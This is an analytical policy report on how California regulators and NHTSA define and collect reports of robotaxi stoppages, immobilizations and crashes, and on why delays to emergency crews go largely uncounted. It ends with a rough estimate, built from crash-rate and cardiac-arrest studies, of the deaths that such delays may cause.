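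The commission has not changed the definition since, and its proposed ruling of September 2026 does not cover stoppage reporting. The proposal deals with airports, exemptions from carrier rules, the reinstatement of suspended permits, the disclosure of operating areas, and vehicles built without driver's controls. It would let CPUC staff restore a suspended company's authorization after the DMV had restored the company's DMV permit, if the company showed it had fixed the cause. It would have no legal effect until the commissioners approved it, which they could do on 8 October at the earliest. Waymo had told the commission in January that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that this rulemaking needed to address.

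### The DMV's immobilization report

The DMV replaced its 2018 rules on 28 April 2026. Companies in commercial service must now send the DMV their federal crash reports, and must keep filing the same information if the federal government drops its own requirement. The new rules also replace disengagement reports with reports on system failures, miles traveled and vehicle immobilizations, as well as hard braking during testing.

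A vehicle immobilization occurs when a car operating without a driver stops in an active travel lane on a public road, cannot continue driving, and must be retrieved or driven by somebody, on the spot or remotely. There is no minimum duration. The company enters each immobilization as a row in a spreadsheet, and the California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) defines the columns.

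The first columns identify the event by date, time, vehicle identification number, latitude and longitude. Makers of privately owned cars can leave these out, but robotaxi companies cannot. The next column gives the road's speed limit in meters per second, so a 25-mile-per-hour limit is recorded as 11.2. The speed limit gives some idea of the danger to traffic coming up behind, but it is less informative about the danger to an ambulance patient, who may be worse off behind a stalled car on a slow, narrow street than on a wide, fast one.

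Companies report the length of the immobilization in minutes, from the stop until a person drives the car. One column covers whether the company tried the driving system, remote assistance or something else before anyone intervened manually. Another covers how the car finally left, whether driven by a test driver, a remote driver, a first responder or a company employee, or taken away by a tow truck. That column could become one of the more useful ones because it would show how often firefighters have to do the company's work.

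The circumstances go into a single column of numbered codes, and the company enters all that apply:

- **1:** the car was blocking an active emergency vehicle or a first responder station.
- **2:** it had stopped on rail tracks.
- **3:** it was interfering with the scene of an active emergency.
- **4:** several of the same manufacturer's vehicles were immobilized at the same time, blocking a travel lane within 50 meters of each other.
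- **5:** something else.

Codes 1 and 3 separate a blocked route from a disrupted scene, which the CPUC's list does not. Code 4 is the first attempt in either agency's rules to record a group failure. Its 50-meter limit suits a cluster on one block, as the North Beach stall of 2023 may have been, but not a citywide failure. If thirty cars stall at separate intersections because they all depend on the same overloaded group of advisers, most will be more than 50 meters from the next one, and the company can file thirty unrelated rows. Anyone analyzing the data could still find the pattern from the times and coordinates, but the code would not flag it.

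The last column is for a narrative, but the instructions call for one only where the company has entered code 5, so a blocked ambulance may appear as the digit 1 with no explanation. As in the CPUC's report, there is no field for how long the ambulance waited, whether it took another street or what kind of call it was on. There is also no field for a dispatch number, which would let a fire department match the row to its own records.

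Companies in commercial service file reports every quarter, and those testing driverless cars file every month. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The companies must also report their miles, so the DMV can for the first time calculate the number of stalled robotaxis per mile driven. It still has no count of the emergencies they passed.

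The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, which contains the rules for commercial service, requires a company to report "after receipt of notice of a vehicle immobilization", but the clause does not state who gives the notice. This could be a serious gap for a privately owned car, since the maker may never hear about the stop. It should matter less for a robotaxi fleet, because the company usually has to send someone to collect the car.

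### Which stops fit which definition

The two definitions overlap less than their names suggest. A robotaxi that stands in a lane for five minutes until a remote adviser responds to its request for help, and then drives away by itself, meets the CPUC's definition but not the DMV's. A driverless truck that breaks down in a lane and needs a tow is a vehicle immobilization under the DMV's definition, but the CPUC does not cover it because it carries no passengers. The same is true of an empty robotaxi that a company is testing without a CPUC permit.

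The December 2025 outage shows how much the choice of definition can change the total. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition. People had to retrieve the car in fewer than 4% of them, or at most 63, and some of those cars were parked out of traffic. Under the DMV's definition, the same day would have produced a few dozen events at most.

Neither definition existed when San Francisco's firefighters wrote most of their reports, but their accounts can serve as a test.

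| Incident | CPUC stoppage event | DMV vehicle immobilization |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes Street, January 2023: Cruise car on a hose until the company moved it five minutes later | Yes, if it needed the company's help | Only if a person had to drive or retrieve it |
| Station 2, 7 June 2023: Waymo car blocked the engine for more than eight minutes until someone could drive it manually | Yes | Yes, if it stood in a travel lane |
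| Julian Avenue, June 2023: Waymo car let passengers out while a rescue crew lost four minutes | Probably not, since drop-offs are excluded | No sign that anyone had to retrieve it |
| Post Street, July 2023: Cruise car kept a ladder truck from using its ladder, then drove off by itself | No, unless an adviser helped it | No |
| Anza Street, June 2022: driverless car drove over charged hoses | No | No |

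The Post Street row is the most troubling because, under both definitions, a car that eventually drives off by itself has not failed, no matter what it blocked in the meantime. The Julian Avenue incident also goes uncounted, because the CPUC treats a drop-off as part of normal driving, even in front of a rescue vehicle. That incident might still enter the CPUC's data if the fire department complained, since companies must also report each complaint and may classify it as lane blocking.

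The Hayes Street row depends on whether a stop that ends with a remote command counts as an immobilization, which the DMV's documents leave unclear. The regulation defines an immobilized car as one that a human must retrieve or drive, and by the DMV's definition a remote assistant does not drive. Yet the template's list of ways to remove a car includes "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". One company could reasonably report every stop that ended with such a command while another reported none, so their rates would differ even if their cars behaved identically.

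Neither system covers cars that kept moving, so both leave out almost all intrusions into a scene, near misses and unpredictable driving, which are three of San Francisco's five categories. The DMV's new reports on hard braking might have included some near misses, but they apply only to testing, not commercial service, and only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. They also would not have included the July 2023 near miss with a firefighter, because the car never slowed down.

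### New duties toward emergency crews

California has also tried to shorten the delays. After the complaints from San Francisco, the legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024, and the DMV wrote the law's provisions into its 2026 rules. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026), an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database of technology rules.

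Companies must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever their cars are on public roads, with enough staff to answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation. A responder standing next to a car must also be able to reach such a person through the car's two-way voice link within 30 seconds. These rules would have helped in cases where the crew could not reach anyone. But in several of the 2023 incidents, the delay came after someone answered. On Sacramento Street, eight to ten minutes passed between the call to Cruise and the car's departure, and the new deadline covers only the first 30 seconds of that time.

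Emergency officials can also send a company a geofencing message that marks out an area for its cars to leave or avoid. According to the California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars inside the area must exit, no others may enter, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

Companies have two minutes to send an instruction, and the street at a fire may still be blocked when that deadline expires. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the wording was deliberate. Commenters had complained that the draft went beyond AB 1777, so the DMV revised its definition of an avoidance area to match the statute, under which the company "must issue direction to its fleet". A car with a working driving system can follow the instruction, but one that has stopped because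 its system can't work out how to proceed may receive the instruction and stay where it is. Geofencing is therefore most useful for keeping more cars from arriving, and it would probably have prevented some of the intrusions in the fire department's file.

### Notices without fines

The third change lets police officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. This addresses the gap in state law that San Francisco had complained about.

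Official documents give different dates for when this began. The Assembly's briefing paper gives 1 January 2026, while the regulation and the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, give 1 July 2026. July is the right date for the DMV's procedure, because the regulation that created it did not take effect until the end of April.

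The briefing paper also states that police do not have to give the DMV a copy, which is true only of traffic stops. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw danger to other people and marked the notice for priority review. The DMV therefore depends on the company to report its own violation, though a company that fails to do so can lose its permit. Outside a traffic stop, the officer must send copies to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours, under the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8*.

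The violation itself carries no set penalty. A human driver would pay a fine, while a robotaxi company receives a notice that it must forward. The notices could still be useful as evidence, because they come from someone outside the company and cover moving cars as well as stopped ones. But only peace officers can issue them. A fire crew would normally have to find a police officer who had seen the violation, and the crew on Hayes Street would have needed one there when the car rolled onto the hose.

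The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car under certain conditions. In 2023, it had to negotiate such restrictions with Cruise. Its grounds for imposing them include an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", as happens when an ambulance is delayed in reaching a patient. Misrepresenting safety information is a ground for immediate suspension.

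The same rules still follow the older approach in their definition of a minimal risk condition. In 2024 the California DMV's regulations still defined it as a "low-risk operating condition". The DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7* replaced this with wording close to SAE's, and a car stopped on a fire hose can meet the new definition.

The DMV's broadest new power does not depend on any of these definitions. The DMV can demand information from a company after a credible report from a public agency, from a member of the public or on social media, and the regulation lists "emergency response interactions" as one possible subject. It can also ask for video, software versions and information on every other incident of the same type. The DMV could obtain the company's records of the incidents on Julian Avenue or Post Street if someone at the fire department had time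 to report them.

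## The federal crash-reporting order

The crash reports that robotaxi companies now send to the California DMV are copies of reports they must already file with the federal government. NHTSA has collected these reports since June 2021 under Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The order's third and latest amendment, issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025.

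NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires crash reports only from companies that the agency has served with the order. In early 2026 these were 106 companies, including carmakers, suppliers, software developers and robotaxi operators. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order covers both automated driving systems (ADS), which robotaxis use, and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but a human driver has to stay fully engaged. The rules for ADS are somewhat stricter.

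### When a company has to file

A robotaxi company has to report an incident on a public road if it meets all of these conditions:

1. **There was a crash.** This means a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death.
2. **The company's car was involved.** It was involved if it hit something. It was also involved if it contributed to another vehicle's impact through its steering, braking, acceleration or "other operational performance", or if someone alleges that it did.
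3. **The ADS was engaged** at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. An attempt to engage it counts, even if the system refused.
4. **The company has notice of the crash.** A news story or a customer's complaint is enough, and the company does not have to have verified it.
5. **The crash was serious enough**, by the thresholds below.

The company has five calendar days to report a crash if somebody died or went to a hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user". That term covers anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so it includes a firefighter standing in the street. The injured person may have been outside the robotaxi, and the air bag or tow may have involved a different vehicle.

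Companies must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if they expect more than $1,000 in property damage. They must also report crashes below that threshold if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. The threshold therefore mainly excludes small crashes in which someone else hit the robotaxi. Before June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash.

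### Four events under the order

| Event | Physical impact? | Damage, injury or death from the impact? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi stops on a fire hose without damaging it | Probably | No | None |
| A robotaxi runs over a hose and damages it | Yes | Yes | Monthly |
| A robotaxi blocks an ambulance for several minutes | No | No | None |
| A human driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits something | Yes, by the human's car | Yes | Five-day, monthly or none, depending on the result |

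In the first event, the Hayes Street incident, a tire rolled onto a hose. That was probably a physical impact with property, but the crew noted no damage or injury, so it was not a crash under the order. The order also covers alleged damage, so if an officer had claimed that the car damaged a coupling, Cruise would have had a crash to report even if it disputed the claim. The five minutes the crew lost do not affect whether the incident counts as a crash.

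The second event happened outside Station 2 in May 2023, when a Cruise car broke several thousand dollars' worth of hose fittings. Under the order's current text, this would require a monthly report even if the damage had been only $200, because the car was the only vehicle involved and it struck an object. The report's narrative is the natural place to mention whether a crew was using the hose, but the company can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential.

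Blocking an ambulance does not meet the first condition, however long the delay and even if the patient dies, because the death has to result from a physical impact. At Seventh and Harrison, a city bus caused the impact, and the dispute about the Cruise cars concerns what happened afterward. A car that delays treatment may make the consequences of a crash worse, but it has not contributed to the impact. So the current order would not require a report of the delay, even if the ambulance crew's account is entirely right.

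In the fourth event, the robotaxi touches nothing, but the company may still have to report it. Stopping in a lane involves braking, and standing there could easily count as "other operational performance". If the human driver hits a cyclist or goes to a hospital, the company must report the crash within five days. If the driver dents a parked car and the repair costs $3,000, the company must include the crash in its monthly report. If the repair costs $600, the company doesn't have to report it, because the robotaxi was neither the only vehicle involved nor the one that struck something.

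The 30-second rule may also exclude a crash in which a driver swerves to avoid a stalled robotaxi that is waiting for a tow truck, if its ADS was switched off ten minutes earlier, even though the car obstructs the road just as it did before. The definition of "engaged" does not settle whether an ADS still counts as engaged while the car sits in a minimal risk condition.

An incident similar to the fourth event occurred on Lincoln Way in June 2023, when a fire engine backed into a parked car and its crew blamed a Cruise car. The crew alleged, in effect, that the Cruise car contributed to another vehicle's impact with property, so the incident is arguably reportable under the order's current text if the damage exceeded $1,000. The alleged contribution was indirect, because the Cruise car had distracted a firefighter, but the order doesn't specify how direct a contribution must be. The company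 would also have to hear about the allegation, and the crew's form went to the fire department's chief.

### What happens to non-crash incidents

In the order's introduction, NHTSA states that it "will consider all information relevant to potential safety defects", including information about non-crash incidents, and that it may open investigations as warranted. The agency does act on non-crash incidents, as it did with its July 2026 letter about emergency scenes.

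However, the statement doesn't require the companies to do anything. They have no form for reporting a blocked ambulance, no deadline, and no penalty for not reporting one, and NHTSA can consider only the incidents it learns about. On its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA invites anyone who witnesses a safety problem with an automated vehicle to report it, but a fire crew that doesn't have time to fill in its own department's form is unlikely to fill in a federal one.

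Before 2021, NHTSA learned of automation crashes "in an ad hoc manner", according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). It relied on the media, referrals from police and local agencies, and companies that chose to tell it. The order was meant to make crash reports consistent and timely. NHTSA still learns of non-crash incidents in much the same way as it learned of crashes before 2021.

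The reporting duty has made a large difference for crashes. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, NHTSA's contact with the companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. The agency has no comparable count of blocked emergency vehicles, so if complaints about them doubled, it could not easily tell whether the cars had become worse, the fleets had grown or news coverage had prompted more people to complain.

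NHTSA can demand a company's records once it opens an investigation. But it needs a reason to investigate, and it may never have one if nobody complains about a fleet's stops.

### The arguments over renewal

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before collecting information from the public. In March 2023, OMB approved collection of the order's reports for three years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) began the renewal process on 4 March 2026 and drew 14 comments, four of them from one person. In late May, the agency asked OMB for three more years. It now called the request a "reinstatement" instead of an "extension", presumably because the old approval had expired.

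NHTSA estimated that complying with the order would take the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that each report takes two hours of work by engineers, managers and lawyers, and puts the annual labor cost at about $2.4 million.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the US market, argued that counting submitted reports misses most of the work, because a manufacturer has to examine every crash it hears about to find out whether the order applies. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under an older federal reporting rule. Many had nothing to do with automation, but the order requires manufacturers to check such claims anyway.

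The alliance also objected to the order's growing reach. By model year 2025, roughly half of new vehicles were available with a form of Level 2 assistance. The alliance argued that a reporting system on that scale should go through formal rulemaking, with public comment, rather than rest on an order the agency can issue by itself. It wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, exclude minor property damage, and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds to match European rules. Repairs after a small bump to a car covered in sensors can easily cost more than the current $1,000 threshold, so the threshold may not exclude many minor crashes.

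This is a good argument about privately owned cars, whose makers may have to piece together what happened from an insurance claim. It is much weaker for robotaxis, because the company operates the cars itself and NHTSA expects such companies to be monitoring all their crashes anyway.

Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organization, supported the renewal but thought the order missed too much. Its best example is how late Ford learned of two fatal crashes. Ford learned of the first, a San Antonio crash involving its BlueCruise driver assistance, from a social media post two weeks after it happened. It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators called a month after the crash. Ford was already collecting data from its vehicles to evaluate the system, but had not designed that program to send crash data. Consumer Reports proposed requiring manufacturers that are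 technically able to monitor their vehicles to identify and report incidents.

Consumer Reports also wanted companies to stop redacting the narratives of crashes on public roads. It cited its own January 2026 survey of 2,228 adults, in which 89% said that companies should have to report collisions "or other incidents that jeopardize safety". Blocking an ambulance fits that wording much better than it fits the order's. But people answering such a question do not have to weigh the burden of reporting, and Consumer Reports did not propose a non-crash category.

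State officials raised a related worry in *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), which argued that patterns of minor failures can be an early sign of a serious defect and that the 2025 amendment discarded some of them. The association slightly misread the amendment by treating the $1,000 threshold and the test of who struck whom as joint requirements, when meeting either is enough. It was right, though, that some small crashes no longer had to be reported.

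NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it had designed the limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary one. A light rear-end collision was one of the few ways a robotaxi's badly chosen stop could show up in crash data.

NHTSA left the order unchanged. It acknowledged that an automated vehicle can contribute to an incident while stationary, but said that the more severe crashes of this kind are still reportable and that it also relies on complaints and media reports. It declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to the reporting burden, and it declined to collect fleet mileage because the order is meant to detect defects, not to compare companies.

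### Why the order counts only crashes

Part of the reason is legal, since Congress charged NHTSA with reducing traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries that result from them. A heart attack at home is not a traffic accident, even if a robotaxi delays the ambulance. The agency also issued the order to find safety defects, and a crash is the most obvious sign of one.

But the law is broader than the order. It allows NHTSA to require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", and the agency already accepts that non-crash incidents can be relevant to defects, so it could probably order companies to report at least some of them. A company might challenge this in court, particularly if the only harm was a delay, but NHTSA cited the burden, not a lack of authority, when it refused to require near-miss reports.

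The burden depends heavily on what companies would have to report. At NHTSA's two hours per report, reporting Waymo's 1,593 stops in the December 2025 outage would have taken almost 3,200 hours, about a sixth of the annual estimate for the whole industry. Reporting ten times the 70 or so incidents that San Francisco's fire department recorded over 17 months would have taken about 1,400 hours. A spreadsheet row like the California DMV's would take much less time than a full crash report.

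Crashes are also easier to verify than delays. NHTSA wanted a "broad and objective" definition that would spare companies "subjective judgment calls". A crash usually causes damage and often involves another driver with a reason to complain, so the agency can compare a company's reports with police records and news stories. A delay leaves much less evidence, and to know what harm it did, someone has to work out when the ambulance would otherwise have arrived and whether that would have helped the patient.

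This is a good reason not to ask companies to estimate the medical harm, but it doesn't justify collecting no data. A robotaxi's logs can record where it stopped and for how long about as objectively as they record an impact. California's temporary rule of early 2025 required very little judgment because it was based only on duration. The fire department knows whether its crew needed the space, even though the company may not.

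### Plans for a permanent rule

No amendment to the order has required companies to report non-crash events. The definition of a crash has stayed essentially the same since 2021, and the 2025 amendment reduced what companies have to report. In its update of 31 July 2026, published about three weeks after its letter on emergency scenes, NHTSA mentioned no plan to add non-crash events.

NHTSA is drafting a rule that would make the order's requirements permanent. According to the law firm Sidley, the proposal may also expand what companies must report, which makes it the most likely place to add a reporting category for incidents other than crashes. The current order's reporting duty ends in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it.

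A separate rule would set performance requirements for automated driving. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to finish it before the end of President Trump's term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The rule would define "behavioral competencies", which could include staying clear of a fire scene, and tests for them. A test can show that a car handles a staged emergency, but not how often the fleet blocks responders at real ones. The rule's entry in the federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, also mentions metrics to "track safety outcomes", so the rule might eventually produce some data on such incidents. The agenda scheduled the first request for public comment for October 2026.

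National rules could also reduce the data available. The carmakers' alliance said it would support a federal data repository if the repository met certain criteria and prohibited separate state and local reporting. NHTSA wants to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. If a federal rule replaced state reporting but kept the current definition of a crash, California would lose its stoppage and immobilization reports, and companies would no longer have to tell either government when a robotaxi blocked an ambulance.

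## Crash-rate studies and the cost of delayed emergency response

Researchers use the federal crash reports to compare robotaxis with human drivers, and Waymo's cars clearly crash less often. None of the main studies measures delays to emergency crews, but we can use medical research on cardiac arrest to make a rough estimate of the harm those delays cause and compare it with the injuries the cars avoid.

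### The crash comparisons

The largest comparison with human drivers is Waymo's own. Waymo tracks crashes that caused a serious injury, any reported injury, or an air bag deployment. Its researchers have described the method in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted the crashes into 11 types and found none that was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

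The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed duplicates from 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents with the automation switched off, and events that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. About one in five met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo car. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles.

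| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Compared with human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues, to January 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% fewer (87–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer (60–75%) |
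| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Nonfatal injury crashes | 81% fewer (68–89%) |

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on only about three crashes, so chance could have affected the figure somewhat. If crashes happen independently, a count of three is consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be about 85% below the 58 crashes expected from the benchmark.

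Waymo and IIHS agree closely on injuries overall but disagree a lot about how often human drivers crash. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo uses driving in the city itself, gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and made no such allowance. For all police-reportable crashes, they found that Waymo's San Francisco rate was only 35% lower than the human rate. The estimated benefit in any one city therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

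Nobody can calculate comparable rates for the other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, November 2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types instead of the number of crashes per mile. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' crash narratives and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for automated vehicles than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. Automated vehicles rear-ended other vehicles about 0.12 times as often as they were rear-ended (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

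This method can't show whether automated vehicles crash less often, but it does show that they were stationary at impact in about 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Other drivers may be scraping past robotaxis that have stopped in awkward places, though the figures don't show whether the robotaxis had a good reason to stop.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they have operated. An outside group reached the same conclusion by a different method. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". These findings do not extend to other companies, or to freeways, which the comparisons leave out.

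Robotaxi crashes injure fewer people partly because the cars are often empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample had nobody aboard. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash hurts someone. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, but this part of the reduction doesn't come from better driving. The estimate of injuries avoided also assumes that people would otherwise have driven all the same miles, so the real number is smaller if robotaxis add traffic.

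Waymo does not report deaths separately because its fleet has not yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison. Human drivers were in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, based on figures from Teoh and colleagues. At that rate, they would have been in about one over the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, so the absence of any fatal Waymo crash in that sample proves little. Over 271 million miles, they would have been in about six.

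### How the rate is built

Waymo's figure for injury crashes shows the method:

1. **Select the crashes.** Waymo starts with its reports under the federal order and keeps those in which anyone was reported hurt, inside or outside its car.
2. **Remove crashes without contact.** It keeps a crash only if there was contact with the Waymo car. It also removes crashes into its cars while they sit in valid parking spaces.
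3. **Divide by miles.** About 182 crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles gives 0.67 per million miles.
4. **Build the human benchmark.** Waymo takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. It then weights the result toward the areas where its cars drive. It counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. The result is 3.77 per million miles.
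5. **Compare.** At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have been in about 1,023 such crashes over the same distance. Subtracting 182 leaves 841 avoided.

The federal order covers only crashes with a physical impact, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything never reaches the first step. The second step removes some cases that the order covers. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and hits a cyclist, Waymo may have to report the crash, but it will not count toward the published rate. This step would also exclude an incident like the one on Lincoln Way in 2023.

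The second step makes the comparison fair. Police databases don't list a vehicle that nothing hit, so they also miss human drivers who cause crashes without contact. Including such crashes for Waymo alone would hold its cars to a stricter standard. But the comparison then leaves out one of the main ways a badly placed stationary car can hurt people.

On its website, Waymo addresses whether its analysis accounts for cars that stop unexpectedly in the road. It says the analysis includes crashes in which another vehicle hits the stopped car. This is true, but it leaves out delays.

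Some research datasets have the same gap. Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) built *AVOID*, an "Autonomous Vehicle Operation Incident Dataset", from official crash reports and news about crashes. It would not include a robotaxi blocking a fire station, although most people would call that an operating incident.

### What a minute costs in cardiac arrest

Cardiac arrest is a natural case for studying the harm from delay, because the heart has stopped pumping and minutes matter. The largest of these studies, *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention* (Goto, Funada and Goto, 2018), analyzed 553,426 adults in Japan who had cardiac arrests outside a hospital between 2010 and 2014. It measured the time from the emergency call to the ambulance's arrival (median seven minutes) and adjusted for age, heart rhythm, help from bystanders and several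 other factors.

Each extra minute of delay lowered the odds of surviving a month by 9% (odds ratio 0.91, 95% interval 0.90 to 0.91) and the odds of surviving without serious brain damage by 11%. Odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, so the effect in percentage points depends on the patient's initial chance of survival. In most patient groups, only about 4% survived, and the effect works out to a drop of roughly 0.35 percentage points per extra minute. Among patients whom a bystander had already shocked with a defibrillator, about 21% survived, and the drop is 1.5 points.

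Goto and colleagues found that defibrillation by a bystander improved the odds of surviving without serious brain damage if the ambulance arrived within 13 minutes, but they could not detect a benefit when it took longer. A three-minute delay may therefore matter more when the ambulance would already have taken 12 minutes.

Other studies vary in their estimates of how response time affects survival. *Developing an analytical tool for evaluating EMS system design changes* (Sund, 2013) combined simulated driving times around Stockholm with survival records and estimated that arriving a minute sooner would raise survival from 3.9% to 4.6%. *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of 4,278 patients in Taipei, found that each minute's delay in advanced care reduced the chance of survival by 7%.

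That 7% is a relative reduction, so for someone with a 4% chance of survival it means a drop of 0.28 percentage points. Treating it as seven percentage points would overstate the additional deaths among such patients by a factor of 25.

The highest estimate comes from *Timing is survival*, a Norwegian model in which calling one minute earlier raises survival in Bergen by 3.5 percentage points, from 47.7% to 51.2%. The starting rate is more than ten times that of most patients in the Japanese registry. The model also multiplies survival by a constant factor for every minute saved, so calling ten minutes earlier would save almost everyone. That is hard to believe, and the 3.5-point estimate is best treated as an upper limit.

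A plausible mechanism for the link is that an electric shock is less likely to stop a chaotic heart rhythm when it comes later. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* followed 3,723 patients in the Amsterdam area with such a rhythm. The first shock stopped it in 93% of cases when it came within six minutes of the emergency call, but success fell to 75% with longer delays.

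All the patient studies are observational, because delaying ambulances at random would be unethical, and their results do not all agree. *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2026) found that patients who waited longer were more likely to regain a heartbeat. Its title suggests that differences between the patients may explain this. For example, crews who arrived late might have attempted resuscitation only on patients with the best prospects. Patients who regain a heartbeat may also still die before leaving the hospital.

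Holmén, Herlitz and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortening Ambulance Response Time Increases Survival in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that ambulance response times in Sweden doubled over 30 years while survival rose substantially. But within the more than 20,000 cases they studied, survival fell as response time increased, according to a summary in *Spotlight on Research*. Better care over the decades could easily have outweighed the effect of slower ambulances, so the national trend doesn't show that delays are harmless.

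### Other emergencies

These numbers do not apply to other emergencies. Someone bleeding after a crash may need a surgeon more than a fast ambulance arrival. Response-time studies also measure time only until the crew reaches the scene. *Quantifying discrepancies between EMS time intervals in the Swedish Registry* describes two common measures, one from the emergency call to arrival and the other from the ambulance's dispatch to arrival. Neither would include time lost at Seventh and Harrison in 2023, where the ambulance was trying to leave.

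A minute of delay can do more harm later in a fire than earlier. Fire engineers often model the rate at which a growing fire releases heat as proportional to the square of the time since it took hold. Under that model, the rate is about 2.6 times as high after eight minutes as after five. The number of deaths that result depends on the building and who is inside, so a formula can't use a single risk per minute for all fires.

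### Estimating deaths from delay

A simple formula gives the expected number of deaths:

**Expected deaths = obstructed responses × share that are time-critical × minutes lost × added risk of death per minute**

In this example, 100 responses are obstructed and 5% of them are time-critical. Each response loses three minutes, and each lost minute adds five percentage points to the risk of death in a time-critical case. The expected number of additional deaths is 100 × 0.05 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.75. All four inputs are illustrative, and the risk per minute is higher than any of the published values above. The next table changes only that risk.

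| Basis for the risk per minute | Added risk, percentage points | Expected deaths per 100 obstructed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative value | 5 | 0.75 |
| Norwegian model, Bergen | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Japanese registry, patients shocked by a bystander | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| Stockholm simulation | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Japanese registry, most patients | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The other inputs matter just as much. Doubling the time-critical share to 10% doubles every result, as does doubling the delay from three minutes to six. But cities often send more than one crew to a serious call, so the patient may lose no time if a robotaxi blocks the fire engine but the ambulance arrives on time.

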